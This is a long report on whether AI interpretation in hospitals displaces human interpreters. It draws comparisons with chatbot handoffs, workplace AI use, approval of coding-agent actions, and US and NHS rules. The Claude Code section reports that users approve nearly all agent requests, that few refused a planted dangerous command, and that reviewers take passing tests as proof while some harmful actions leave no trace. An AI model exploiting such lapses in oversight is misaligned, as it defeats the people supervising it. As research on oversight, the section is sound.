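| İlkılıç and colleagues | 82% of Finnish respondents had used it, few of them in health | Unclear |
| University of Surrey's Centre for Translation Studies | 47 of 187 NHS trusts reported using it | Unclear |
| Cronin and colleagues | 61% of Irish GPs in a survey used Google Translate | Unclear |
| Ficerai-Garland and colleagues | Used an app when no interpreter or translation was available | Gap-filling |
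| Ficerai-Garland and colleagues | Left a poor phone interpreter for an app | Substitution |

The largest numbers are all in the rows where it is unclear whether machine translation replaced an interpreter. The clear cases are single accounts, which show that substitution happens but not that it is common.

### St James's Hospital and the Irish budget

So far, most users have been individuals with free apps. A hospital that buys a tool for everyone could change interpreter use much faster, and St James's in Dublin, Ireland's largest acute general hospital, set out to buy one in 2026. Mc Donagh (2026), in *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*, reports 9,382 interpreter assignments there in 2025, or about 26 a day. Most took less than an hour, and the "vast majority" required the interpreter to come to the hospital.

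The hospital gave two purposes for the tool. The first was to help staff make themselves understood in urgent situations. Here the tool should mostly fill a gap, because an interpreter who has to travel can't help in the first few minutes. The second was for short appointments, when patients have to answer quick questions about their medical history. Here the tool could easily replace an interpreter, since so many of the hospital's bookings are already short. Taking a medical history also isn't low-risk, because the answer to a quick question might reveal an allergy.

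Ukrainian, Russian, Romanian, Portuguese and Polish accounted for 70% of the assignments. Translation tools tend to do better in widely used languages like these, which makes substitution more likely because staff may find that a tool works well enough to stop booking interpreters. A phone or video interpreter could also be available sooner than one who has to travel, and would keep a professional in the conversation.

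St James's is not unusual. Tallaght University Hospital, also in Dublin, booked interpreters 10,793 times in 64 languages between January 2024 and early June 2025, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Dublin hospital hired interpreters for foreign-language patients nearly 11,000 times*. Interpreters attended 79% of those bookings in person.

These bookings are a growing expense for the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service. Its spending on translation and interpreting rose from €2.24 million in 2020 to €11.29 million in 2025, according to totals that a member of parliament requested (HSE, *Question from Deputy Carol Nolan*, 2026) and the Irish news site Gript (2026) published. The HSE spent another €3.66 million in the first three months of 2026. At that rate, it would spend about €14.6 million that year, 30% more than in 2025.

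The HSE officially supports professional interpreters. In a parliamentary answer in July 2025, it said that it was important to use interpreters who are neutral, independent and bound to confidentiality (HSE, 2025). By February 2026, Deputy Marie Sherlock had asked the health minister how cuts to the interpretation service were consistent with the HSE's own good-practice guidelines (HSE, *Question from Deputy Marie Sherlock*, 2026).

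The national total was still rising at the time, so any cuts must have been local or too recent to show. A service can also spend more yet turn down more requests if the number of patients who need an interpreter grows faster than its budget. The spending figures and the question about cuts contain no mention of AI as a cause, but they show why a manager might welcome a tool that removes the need to book an interpreter.

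St James's asked for quotations by July 22 and planned to choose a supplier based on cost and functionality. By December, Emerson (2026) had called AI translation in Irish health care a good news story in an Irish Times column, *Lost in translation*, arguing that if it can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places.

Noise and time pressure make translation hard in an emergency department, but machine translation has the most to offer there because the patient can't wait for an interpreter to arrive. For a planned outpatient appointment, the hospital has had weeks to book one. Machine translation could therefore be a clear success in the emergency department and still make care worse in outpatient clinics.

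### How a hospital could find out

None of these surveys, reviews or interview studies counted interpreter bookings before and after a hospital introduced AI, and none measured an escalation rate. St James's could do both, mostly with records it already has.

Comparing this year's bookings with last year's would not be enough, because demand for interpreters also changes. Suppose that demand grew by 30% in a year, in line with the HSE's spending, and the hospital's bookings stayed the same. The hospital would have made 30% more bookings without the tool, so the tool would have replaced 23% of them (0.30 ÷ 1.30). Bookings could also fall for reasons unrelated to the tool, for example if many Ukrainian patients learned English or went home.

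The hospital would need an estimate of how many bookings it would have made without the tool. One way to get this is to introduce the tool ward by ward, in random order, so that the wards still waiting show what would have happened anyway. The hospital could then work out the amount of substitution without asking any doctor what they would have done:

substituted cases = bookings expected without the tool − bookings made + escalations.

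In this formula, the bookings made include interpreters called during an AI session. Suppose the hospital would have made 800 bookings in a month without the tool, roughly what St James's makes now. With the tool it makes 650, of which 50 are escalations from the machine. Then 800 − 650 + 50 = 200 cases that would have gone to an interpreter began with the machine instead. If staff used the machine 1,000 times that month, the other 800 uses were gap-filling. A vendor could describe the same month as 1,000 patients helped, with an escalation rate of 5%.

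The hospital would also have to know how many patients needed an interpreter, so it would have to record each patient's language and link it to every appointment. Without that number, it cannot calculate expert involvement from its count of interpreters. It should count minutes as well as bookings, to detect conversations that start with an interpreter but switch to an app.

It would need a fairly large number of conversations to detect a modest change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in expert involvement from 40% to 35%, the usual formula gives

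n = 7.84 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,470

conversations with the tool and the same number without it. The real study would need more, because conversations on the same ward resemble each other. A large hospital could still collect them within months. It would take much longer to get enough consent discussions for a separate answer, and those are the ones that matter most.

Many staff already have Google Translate on their phones, so wards without the new tool would still have machine translation. The trial would therefore measure the effect of adding an officially approved tool to whatever staff already do in private. To measure that private use, researchers would have to ask staff or patients, ideally on the day of the appointment.

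Monash Health could run a different version, because its patients speak many more languages than the 10 in its AI trial. It could compare the change in interpreter bookings for those 10 languages with the change for languages the tool doesn't cover. If bookings fell in the first group and held steady in the second, the tool would be the most likely reason. Common and rare languages may follow different trends, though, so Monash would need at least a year or two of earlier bookings to check that the two groups followed similar trends before the trial.

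The hospital that runs the trial should keep its interpreter staffing unchanged throughout. Otherwise it will be unclear whether doctors used the machine because they preferred it or because interpreters had become harder to get. The hospital should also keep counting for a year or more afterwards. Doctors may rely on the tool more once it is familiar, and a hospital that wants to save money may not reduce its interpreting contract until it comes up for renewal.

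## What happens to human contact when AI answers first in other services and workplaces?

Human contact has fallen in some services and workplaces where AI answers first, held steady in others, and risen in at least one. Much depends on who can start the handoff and whether they notice when the AI fails. Companies that run chatbots can count handoffs more easily than hospitals can, because their systems record every conversation and whether a staff member joined it.

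### How many chats reach a person

When Alibaba let an AI agent answer customers on Taobao, its shopping site, nearly two thirds of the agent's chats ended up with a human. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 647 customer service workers in August 2024. For 302 of them, the AI agent handled standard problems while the worker watched and could take over. The other 345 answered all their chats themselves.

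The AI agent handled 11,069 chats. A monitoring program passed 44.1% of them to a worker because the problem was beyond the AI, and 8.6% because the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. Workers took over another 12.3% on their own initiative, and the AI finished the remaining 35.0% alone.

Expert involvement barely changed despite an escalation rate of 65%, because standard problems made up only 5.8% of the chats in the study. If the AI finished 35% of those alone, a worker still took part in about 98% of all chats (1 − 0.058 × 0.35). The share of all customers who reached a human was lower, because an older, rule-based chatbot had already solved some customers' problems before any worker or AI agent saw them.

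Wang and colleagues matched each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled from the start.

| Who took over, and why | Share of the AI's chats | Length | Rating out of 5 | Customers who came back within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, after a technical alert | 44.1% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker, after an alert about an upset customer | 8.6% | +41% | −0.93 | +6 points |
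| Worker, without an alert | 12.3% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 points (borderline) |
| Nobody | 35.0% | −65% | −0.86 | No clear change |

Human workers could often recover a chat after a technical failure but did much worse once the customer was upset. Part of that gap may come from how the chats were matched. The program picked out customers who had become angry, while the matched chats presumably included many customers who never would have. But workers also tried less hard with the angry customers. They replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions, perhaps because they thought it was too late to save the conversation.

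Alibaba paid workers the same for a standard chat whether or not they took it over, so stepping in meant more work for no more money. This rule covered every escalated chat, so it can't explain why workers made less effort with upset customers in particular. Workers still stepped in unprompted 1,362 times, which is more impressive given that they weren't paid extra for it.

Customers whose problems never went to the AI got slightly better service. Their chats were 1.8% shorter, their ratings were 0.09 points higher, and workers switched away from them less often. The AI had freed some of the workers' time, and because Alibaba kept the workers, they could spend that time on other customers. The experiment ran for only 17 days, too short to show whether the company would keep paying for that time.

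Airbnb made its support assistant less likely to refer customers to a human, yet about as many customers reached one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, compared the company's old assistant with a new one in a randomised test of 2,674 users that ended in March 2026. The share of replies that offered a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, and the share that sent the customer to a human after a request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%. The rate of actual handoffs was 8.56% with the old assistant and 8.20% with the new one.

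Customers could ask for a human at any point, and the company sent some sensitive matters, such as identity checks, straight to staff. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the old assistant had been offering humans to people who didn't need them. That is plausible, but if the handoff rates are shares of users, the test was too small to rule out that they fell by two percentage points, or nearly a quarter. It also compared escalation rates between two chatbots, so it didn't measure how many customers would have spoken to a human without a chatbot.

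### Customers who would rather skip the chatbot

Unlike doctors, who often avoid the human expert, many customers try to avoid chatbots. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) first asked 400 people about a recent customer service experience. Nearly four in five chatbot users had waited less than a minute, compared with about a quarter to a third of live-agent users. But chatbots had solved only 34% to 42% of the problems, while live agents had solved 79% to 87%.

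The researchers then tested how people weigh speed against the risk of failure. Participants chose between waiting in line for an agent who would certainly solve the problem and starting at once with a chatbot that might fail. If it failed, they would have to wait in line for the agent after all. The expected time with the chatbot is

chatbot's time + (1 − p) × (wait + agent's time),

where p is the chance that the chatbot succeeds. Suppose each stage takes 20 seconds. Going straight to the agent takes 40 seconds. Starting with the chatbot takes 50 seconds on average if it succeeds a quarter of the time, 40 if it succeeds half the time, and 30 if it succeeds three quarters of the time. Someone who only wanted to save time would start with the chatbot whenever p was above one half.

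Each participant made 33 such choices in three sets of 11, then experienced three of them in real time. A person minimising their time would pick the chatbot in about 5.5 choices out of 11. Participants picked it less often, even in a version that removed the words "chatbot" and "agent" and made both stages certain. In that version, they chose the two-stage route in about 4.5 choices out of 11 when the stages were short and 4.3 when they were long. They chose it even less often when the second stage depended on chance.

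Labelling the first stage as a chatbot made no clear difference when the stages were short, but put people off somewhat more when they were long. In a separate test where a human and a chatbot offered identical service, 56 of 113 people chose the human and 57 chose the chatbot. So people mostly disliked the prospect of a transfer, not the chatbot. Kagan and colleagues call this "gatekeeper aversion".

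A doctor with an AI interpreter faces a similar two-stage process and might also prefer to start with the human interpreter. However, participants always knew when the chatbot had failed, and the agent always fixed the problem, while a doctor may never learn that a translation was wrong. Participants also risked only a minute or so of their own time.

A better handoff could reduce human contact overall. Kagan and colleagues suggest letting customers whose chatbot has failed reach an agent sooner, and showing everyone the average time for each route. Participants used the chatbot more when the wait after a failure was shorter. The researchers estimate that these changes could save a company up to 19.7% of its staffing costs, because more people would start with the chatbot and some of them would never need an agent. Similarly, if a hospital made it easier to switch from AI to an interpreter,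 more doctors might start with the AI, as the doctor in the invented clinic did when expecting to catch its errors.

### When a company counts handoffs as failures

Companies have a strong financial reason to keep customers away from staff. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field test of an AI sales agent, puts the cost of a conversation at $0.06 with the agent and $3.40 with a human. The agent asked customers what they needed about as often as human sales staff did (82% and 81% of conversations), so the cheaper service wasn't obviously worse.

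A manager who sees those prices may set a target for "containment" or "deflection", the share of conversations that never reach staff. But a customer who gives up counts the same as one whose problem is solved. Suppose 1,000 customers start with a chatbot that solves 400 of their problems, a rate within the range in Kagan and colleagues' survey. If the other 600 all reach a human, containment is 40%, and at the prices above the company pays 1,000 × $0.06 + 600 × $3.40 = $2,100.

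Suppose the company now hides the button for reaching a human behind several menus, and half of those 600 customers give up. Containment rises to 70% and the cost falls to $1,080, although the chatbot has solved no more problems than before. A team with a containment target therefore gains by adding menus, asking customers to rephrase their questions and removing phone numbers from the website. The team can end up trapping customers without intending to, just by keeping the design changes that raise containment.

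Counting repeat contacts, as Alibaba does, would expose some of this, because many customers with unsolved problems come back, but it would miss those who give up for good. A hospital that judged its AI interpreter by the minutes of human interpreting it saved could also miss patients who misunderstood their treatment, because they might not return or might go to a different department.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a firm that cut human support and then began to restore it. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 human agents. That December it said it had hired nobody for a year.

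In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). He promised that customers would always be able to reach a human if they wanted one, a choice Klarna would pay for.

Klarna's reversal was smaller than the headlines suggested. The new scheme had two freelance agents at the time, and a spokesperson said the company was "very much still AI-first". CX Dive reported that the chatbot was still handling two thirds of enquiries, the same share as at its launch, and that repeat problems had fallen by 25%. One aim of the scheme was to replace the thousands of outsourced workers Klarna already used, so it might improve human support without giving more customers access to it.

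It is also unclear whether Klarna ever made humans hard to reach. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tried the chatbot in 2024, found that it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him on to staff. The chatbot's two-thirds share is the proportion of enquiries it handled. Readers could tell whether customers lost human contact only if Klarna also published how many reached a person before it introduced the chatbot and how many do now.

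### Patients deciding whether to seek care

A chatbot can also bring in people who would otherwise never have contacted an expert. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot* (Habicht et al., 2024) studied talking-therapy services in England's NHS. Referrals rose by 15% in services that let patients refer themselves through a chatbot, compared with 6% in similar services without one. Referrals of ethnic minority patients rose by 29% in the services with the chatbot.

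The services chose whether to adopt the chatbot, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap, and several of the researchers worked for the company that makes it. But the result makes sense, because the chatbot replaced a form or a phone call, not a therapist. Patients asked for human help by finishing the conversation, and the NHS paid for that help. The study counted people referred, which is closer to expert involvement than an escalation rate would be, but a service with more referrals and no more therapists may only have a longer waiting list.

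People also ask general-purpose chatbots about their symptoms, but these chatbots don't book appointments. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to decide what might be wrong and what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models from 2024 or whatever source they would normally use.

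On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used them named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the group without an assigned model.

Gezzer Ortega, a surgeon who discusses the study in UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, blames the way people and the AI interacted. People left out important details, got inconsistent answers from the AI or misunderstood it, and didn't always follow good advice. A newer model might ask better questions, but a high score on a medical test doesn't show that it would.

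Participants made decisions about imaginary illnesses, so a wrong decision harmed nobody, and the study can't show whether chatbots make real people see a doctor more or less often. It does show that people often fail to recognise when they need an expert, even when using a chatbot that can answer most of the questions correctly. A doctor using an AI interpreter can judge illness better than the participants could, but is no better at judging a translation.

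AI can also support a visit that will happen anyway. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared specially designed AI agents with a plainer chatbot among Americans preparing for an upcoming appointment. For these patients, AI could improve the conversation with a clinician rather than replace it. The design can't test whether people would have skipped the appointment.

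### Asking Claude before a colleague

At work, the expert is often a colleague. In August 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that staff had begun asking Claude first when they had questions they used to ask each other.

One employee asked far more questions than before but took 80% to 90% of them to Claude. Colleagues would therefore get fewer questions unless the employee's total had risen at least five- to tenfold. Another employee relied on their team 80% less but described the remaining 20% as crucial. About half of the interviewees said collaboration in their team hadn't changed.

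Some staff were glad they no longer had to feel bad about taking up a colleague's time with questions. A nurse who doesn't want to pull a bilingual colleague away from other patients is in a similar position. Calling a professional interpreter is different because taking the call is the interpreter's job.

The loss of human contact may mostly affect people who are still learning. One senior engineer found it sad that junior staff came with fewer questions, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. Even if Claude answers their questions well, a colleague might have noticed that they were asking the wrong ones. Staff also worried about losing the skills needed to supervise Claude. One security engineer described a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", with a flaw that only an experienced person would spot.

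Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, so they would not have asked a colleague about it. But all these findings are impressions from employees of Anthropic, which sells Claude, and their answers were not anonymous. Anthropic didn't count how many questions staff asked each other before and after they started using Claude.

In the six months after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by 25% relative to comparison sites (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*). The comparison sites were similar sites in Russia and China, where fewer people could use ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where it was less useful at the time.

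This is better evidence of substitution than the survey, because the researchers measured behaviour and had a comparison group. Programmers chose where to take their questions, and volunteers spent time answering them. The fall still doesn't measure the change in expert involvement, which would require knowing how many questions programmers had in total and how many they took to colleagues instead. A programmer who used to find an old answer on the site may never have contacted anyone.

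When a programmer asks ChatGPT instead of Stack Overflow, the answer usually stays in a private chat, where the next person with the same problem can't find it. The shared knowledge that Acemoglu and colleagues worry about could therefore shrink even if every programmer got a good answer. Hospitals have less shared knowledge to lose this way, because interpreted conversations leave no such public record.

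### Approving what an agent does

Programmers increasingly give whole tasks to AI agents, which write code, run commands and change files. The programmer is then the human expert and can supervise the agent more or less closely. By default, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally approved each action before the agent took it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users let the agent run without approvals more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions skipped all approvals about 20% of the time, while people with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Interruptions rose from 5% of the agent's turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones.

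Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to watching and stepping in. The figures fit that interpretation, but they have other explanations. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may give it harder tasks. An agent that never pauses for approval also gives people more occasions to interrupt it.

Some interruptions did not catch a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32% of cases, and interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If the same shares apply to experienced users, they corrected or informed the agent in about 3% of turns (0.09 × 0.32).

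Across companies that build their own agents on Claude, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some kind of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. This is probably because a complex task can involve hundreds of steps, and people don't want to approve every one. Doctors say they do the reverse, saving interpreters for more serious conversations.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that when users had to approve actions, they approved 97% of requests. Like a low escalation rate, this could mean either that the agent was safe or that users weren't paying attention.

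Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, which it made the default for most individual and small-team users that August. Still, the research on automation bias would predict the decline during a session.

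The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. People seem to pay more attention to one large decision than to many small ones. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise found that developers supervise when they set up the agent, plan the task and check the results. Counting approvals alone would therefore understate how much they supervise.

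People can miss problems when they check an AI agent's work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which developers struggled to review unfamiliar code from an agent and sometimes took passing tests as proof that it was correct. It also notes that some harmful actions leave no trace in the finished code. Researchers know little about whether people who review the code carefully also look closely at what the agent asks permission to do.

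The agent can also start the contact. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask the user a question more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions are a form of automatic escalation. Unlike permission requests, they come when the agent is unsure. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

### Which of these choices resemble a clinician's?

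A clinician using an AI interpreter decides whether to call a human one and loses time by calling, but the patient bears most of the harm from a mistake. The clinician also can't check half of the conversation. None of the other cases combines all four of these features.

| Case | Who could bring in a human | Who bore the cost of doing so | What researchers or companies measured |
|---|---|---|---|
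| Alibaba (Wang and colleagues) | Monitoring program or worker | Worker, in unpaid effort | Escalation rate, with enough detail to estimate expert involvement |
| Airbnb (Zhao and colleagues) | Customer, assistant or fixed rule | Company, and customer in time | Escalation rate |
| Chatbot experiments (Kagan and colleagues) | Customer at the start, then automatic | Customer, in time | Where people started |
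| Klarna (Ivanova) | Customer | Company | Share of enquiries the chatbot handled |
| NHS therapy chatbot | Patient, through the chatbot | NHS | Number of referrals |
| Public using language models | Participant, in imagined cases | Nobody | Whether people chose the right care |
| Anthropic staff (Anthropic) | Employee | Colleague, in time | Neither, only staff impressions |
| Stack Overflow | Person with the question | Volunteers | Activity on one website |
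| Claude Code (Anthropic) | User or agent | User, in time | Approvals and interruptions |

Customer service is the poorest comparison with medical interpreting. Customers want their own problem solved, usually know when it hasn't been, and often prefer a human from the start. If they lose human contact, the company has probably made it hard to get. They are more like the families in Chicago who could call an interpreter from a tablet in the room, because in both cases the person who needs help can ask for it. The therapy chatbot is also a poor comparison, because its purpose was to connect people with human services, while an AI interpreter can complete the conversation without a human interpreter.

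Programmers who ask Claude before a colleague are closer to the doctors in the interviews, who also had a quick option at hand and would have had to take up someone else's time to get a better answer. But programmers can run the code to see whether it works, so they are more likely to discover that they should have asked a colleague. Users answering the approval requests also resembled clinicians, because they had work to finish and the machine was nearly always right. They stopped looking closely, even when shown a dangerous command in a language they could read.

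The Alibaba workers may be the closest match to doctors. They were busy professionals looking after several people at once, stepping in took effort, and the customer suffered if they didn't. Without an alert, they took over about one chat in eight. But they could read both sides of the conversation, and a program was used to detect problems they might miss. A doctor listening to a translation from Cantonese would probably step in less often, even if the machine failed at the same rate.

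## Which designs keep human experts involved?

The most reliable designs bring in an interpreter without relying on a busy clinician to notice a problem. A rule can require an interpreter for certain cases, or the system can call one automatically. But someone has to decide which cases the rule covers, and a system that calls interpreters automatically has to detect its own errors. Optional escalation avoids both difficulties and costs the least to set up, but it leaves the decision to the clinician, who has the most reason to continue without an interpreter.

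### Making the human easier to choose

The cheapest improvement is a button that adds an interpreter to the session without ending it. Evidence from the bedside phones and video carts suggests that staff would then call interpreters more often, at least where they now have to look for a device.

In 2022/23, only 101 of 1,082 eligible primary care sites in Hampshire and the Isle of Wight had any language support, according to NHS England, which oversees the English health service. The local NHS board simplified access across the region by moving to a single interpreting company in December 2023, giving each GP practice an ID number for requests and publicising the service. Use rose from 67,375 minutes in 2022 to 265,668 in 2024, and the board reported lower costs. Much of the growth probably came from sites that had no service before, so this is better evidence that opening up access increases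 use than that saving a few seconds on each call does.

In the invented clinic, the doctor who believed the AI erred only 6% of the time called an interpreter for 10 of 100 encounters. If an interpreter took 2 minutes instead of 6, the same doctor would call one for 30 encounters, and the total true cost would fall from 1,240 to 1,020. But a doctor who thought the AI was as good as a human interpreter would still never call one.

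Short waits depend on having enough interpreters, some of whom will be idle at any moment. This need not cost more if a hospital currently overpays agencies. Nottingham University Hospitals built up its own pool of trained volunteers and paid interpreters, with outside companies as backup. By March 2024 it had 87 interpreters covering 59 languages and handled 25,000 bookings a year. NHS England reports that the service saved almost £1 million between 2015 and 2021, compared with 2014/15 costs.

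A hospital could also make a human interpreter the default. The software would call an interpreter at the start of every session and translate only until the interpreter joined, so the doctor wouldn't have to request one. This resembles booking interpreters in advance, which produced some of the largest increases in interpreter use.

At the Californian phone prices of $20 to $50 for ten minutes, 1,000 such conversations would cost $20,000 to $50,000, and many of them would be about appointment times. Staff could also get used to dismissing the offer of an interpreter, as they do with other pop-ups. The hospital could ask for a reason each time they dismiss it, which would take a few seconds and leave a record.

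### The American rule on machine translation

American law requires escalation to a human for some written translations under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform. Section 1557 bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the current regulation in 2024.

The regulation *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR) requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language. A discharge sheet with drug doses clearly needs this review, while a notice about parking probably doesn't.

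The regulation separately requires providers to offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs speech interpreted. A qualified interpreter has demonstrated proficiency in both languages, interprets accurately and impartially, and follows the profession's ethical principles.

It is unclear whether the review requirement also covers AI interpreters. HHS's letter to providers, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), describes machine translation as "text based". But *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025), a guide from the advocacy group National Health Law Program, treats machine translation as including speech. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, the rules neither clearly include nor exclude AI.

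The broader reading would be hard to apply because nobody can check a spoken sentence before the patient hears it. To comply, a hospital would in effect have to put a human in the conversation.

On either reading, a hospital that uses an AI interpreter for a medical conversation must still offer a human one. Haynes cites the 2024 letter to support the claim that HHS has ruled out AI as a substitute for interpreters in clinical, legal and consent-related contexts, but the letter contains no such statement. The duty to offer a qualified interpreter is the stronger legal argument against substitution.

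However, patients can decline an interpreter. If a patient wants an accompanying adult to interpret instead, the regulation requires the patient to ask in private, with a qualified interpreter present, and staff to document the request. It sets out no such procedure for a patient who agrees to use an app. A receptionist could say that the tablet is ready now and an interpreter will take half an hour, then record that the patient declined the interpreter.

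In an emergency, the letter also allows a paramedic to use machine translation while somebody finds an interpreter, if no other language help is available. A qualified human must then check the translation as soon as practicable. For text that doesn't need review, HHS advises warning patients that the translation may contain errors. The letter explains how HHS understood the regulation at the time and does not bind the public.

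### Is the rule still in force?

The language requirements survived the legal changes of 2025 and the first seven months of 2026. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the regulation's gender identity provisions in Tennessee v. Kennedy. A June notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force, and HHS announced that the "core protections" still applied. The federal code still required human review on July 20, 2026.

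President Trump's March 2025 order making English the official language did not remove these duties. Health care providers must still offer language services under Section 1557, according to KFF's *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States*. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* says the order and the Justice Department's memo on it apply only to federal agencies.

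Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the older legal basis for language access, has also become weaker. HHS used to apply it to practices that harmed a group unintentionally, but in July 2026 limited it to intentional discrimination. If a hospital's AI interpreter made far more errors in Somali than in Spanish, Somali speakers would now find it hard to challenge the hospital under Title VI, because the hospital presumably didn't choose the software to harm them. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, points out that the change affects only Title VI, so Section 1557 still applies.

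### NHS England's framework

NHS England published a less specific framework in May 2025. It tells NHS trusts to use AI for interpreting only under a clearly defined trust policy and a risk assessment. It also calls for a national briefing on when AI is suitable, when staff should use an alternative such as a phone interpreter, and who is responsible if something goes wrong.

The framework has to deal with an existing practice. It describes the apps as "currently widely used across the NHS", according to Digital Health's *NHSE warns that AI translation apps could impact patient safety* (2025). Few trusts had a formal policy on machine translation in 2023, so most would have had to write one or stop their staff from using AI to interpret.

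As in America, a general duty hasn't ensured that NHS staff call interpreters. NHS organisations already had legal duties to communicate accessibly when a national programme reviewed the care of recent migrant women with language barriers who had lost a baby. Staff had documented no professional interpreting in 73% of cases, and half the women had no interpreting at all. Software that blocked completion of a consent form without an interpreter's ID number would be stricter, although staff might then call the interpreter only for the signature.

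### Which conversations are critical?

A hospital first has to decide which conversations need a human. Deeana Jang, a civil rights lawyer whom Haynes interviewed, said that federal rules require a human in the loop but don't clearly define a "critical" conversation. Each health system therefore sets its own definition. HHS judges compliance case by case, so a hospital may not learn that its definition was wrong until someone complains.

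The table for the invented clinic assumes that the doctor trusts the AI completely and calls an interpreter only when a rule requires it. H is again the harm of a misunderstanding, measured in minutes.

| Encounters that require an interpreter | Calls | Time | Harm | Total true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 1,590 | 1,690 |
| H = 1,000 | 10 | 150 | 1,090 | 1,240 |
| H = 200 or more | 30 | 250 | 890 | 1,140 |
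| H = 50 or more | 60 | 400 | 815 | 1,215 |
| All | 100 | 600 | 795 | 1,395 |

The best rule requires an interpreter for 30 encounters and achieves the same total as a doctor who judges the machine perfectly. Requiring an interpreter for every encounter is better than no rule, but worse than the clinic's total without AI (1,255), because staff wait for a human to confirm appointment times.

Haynes offers a hypothetical framework with three tiers. It requires a human interpreter for informed consent, end-of-life discussions, mental health visits, severe emergencies and complex diagnoses. It allows AI with human review for discharge instructions, visit preparation and routine primary care follow-up. It allows AI alone for scheduling, directions, public information and portal messages about non-urgent issues.

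The framework's top tier is fairly uncontroversial, but the middle tier has a gap. For live follow-up visits, which fall in this tier, the framework replaces review with "ready access" to a human interpreter in case of uncertainty, so escalation is again optional.

These tiers also assume that staff can classify a conversation in advance. One of Haynes's examples of routine follow-up is the question "Any new issues?", but a patient could answer by reporting chest pain. Staff can't know that a portal message isn't urgent until someone reads it. The Brazilian patient with nausea might also have seemed routine until a student called an interpreter.

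A hospital could reduce this problem by requiring an interpreter for certain events as well as certain topics. For example, staff would have to call one when a patient reported a new symptom, a doctor changed a medicine or anyone needed a signature. The rule would still fail if the machine didn't translate the new symptom.

The tiers should also depend on the language. Officials at the California Health and Human Services Agency gave Haynes the example of a model that is 95% accurate on Spanish discharge summaries but less than 80% accurate on mental health material in Hmong or Tagalog. If a machine translates a language poorly enough, even directions to the radiology department may need a human or a translation somebody has already checked.

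### When no interpreter is available

A rule requiring staff to call an interpreter fails if none is available. Contra Costa Health, a public health system in California, has 11 full-time interpreters for its hospitals, clinics and detention facilities. It has to cover more than a dozen languages, including rare ones such as Khmu. Staff told Haynes that calls dropped, equipment was old and nights were especially difficult. Some emergency and maternity patients spoke languages that even the system's outside interpreting company could not cover.

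County policy requires a person to be involved in all direct communication with patients. Clinicians have some discretion in emergencies, such as when they need to share lab results or treatment instructions and can't get an interpreter. This exception exists for patients who could otherwise get no explanation at all, but a shortage of interpreters may make it the usual practice at night. Contra Costa is testing AI for drafting written translations, which does little to solve that problem.

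NHS England cites an estimate that the NHS spends about £75.5 million a year on translation and interpreting and would need £250 million to £300 million to meet demand. Requiring human interpreters only for critical conversations would cost less, but could still take many more interpreter hours than the NHS now buys.

### Letting the system call an interpreter

Automatic escalation often uses a confidence threshold. The software scores how likely its translation is to be right and calls a human interpreter if the score is below the threshold. A higher threshold catches more errors but causes more needless calls.

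Suppose an AI interpreter handles 1,000 conversations, 100 of which contain a serious error, and a human interpreter who takes over always corrects the error. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Call an interpreter when confidence is below | Calls | Errors caught | Errors missed | Needless calls |
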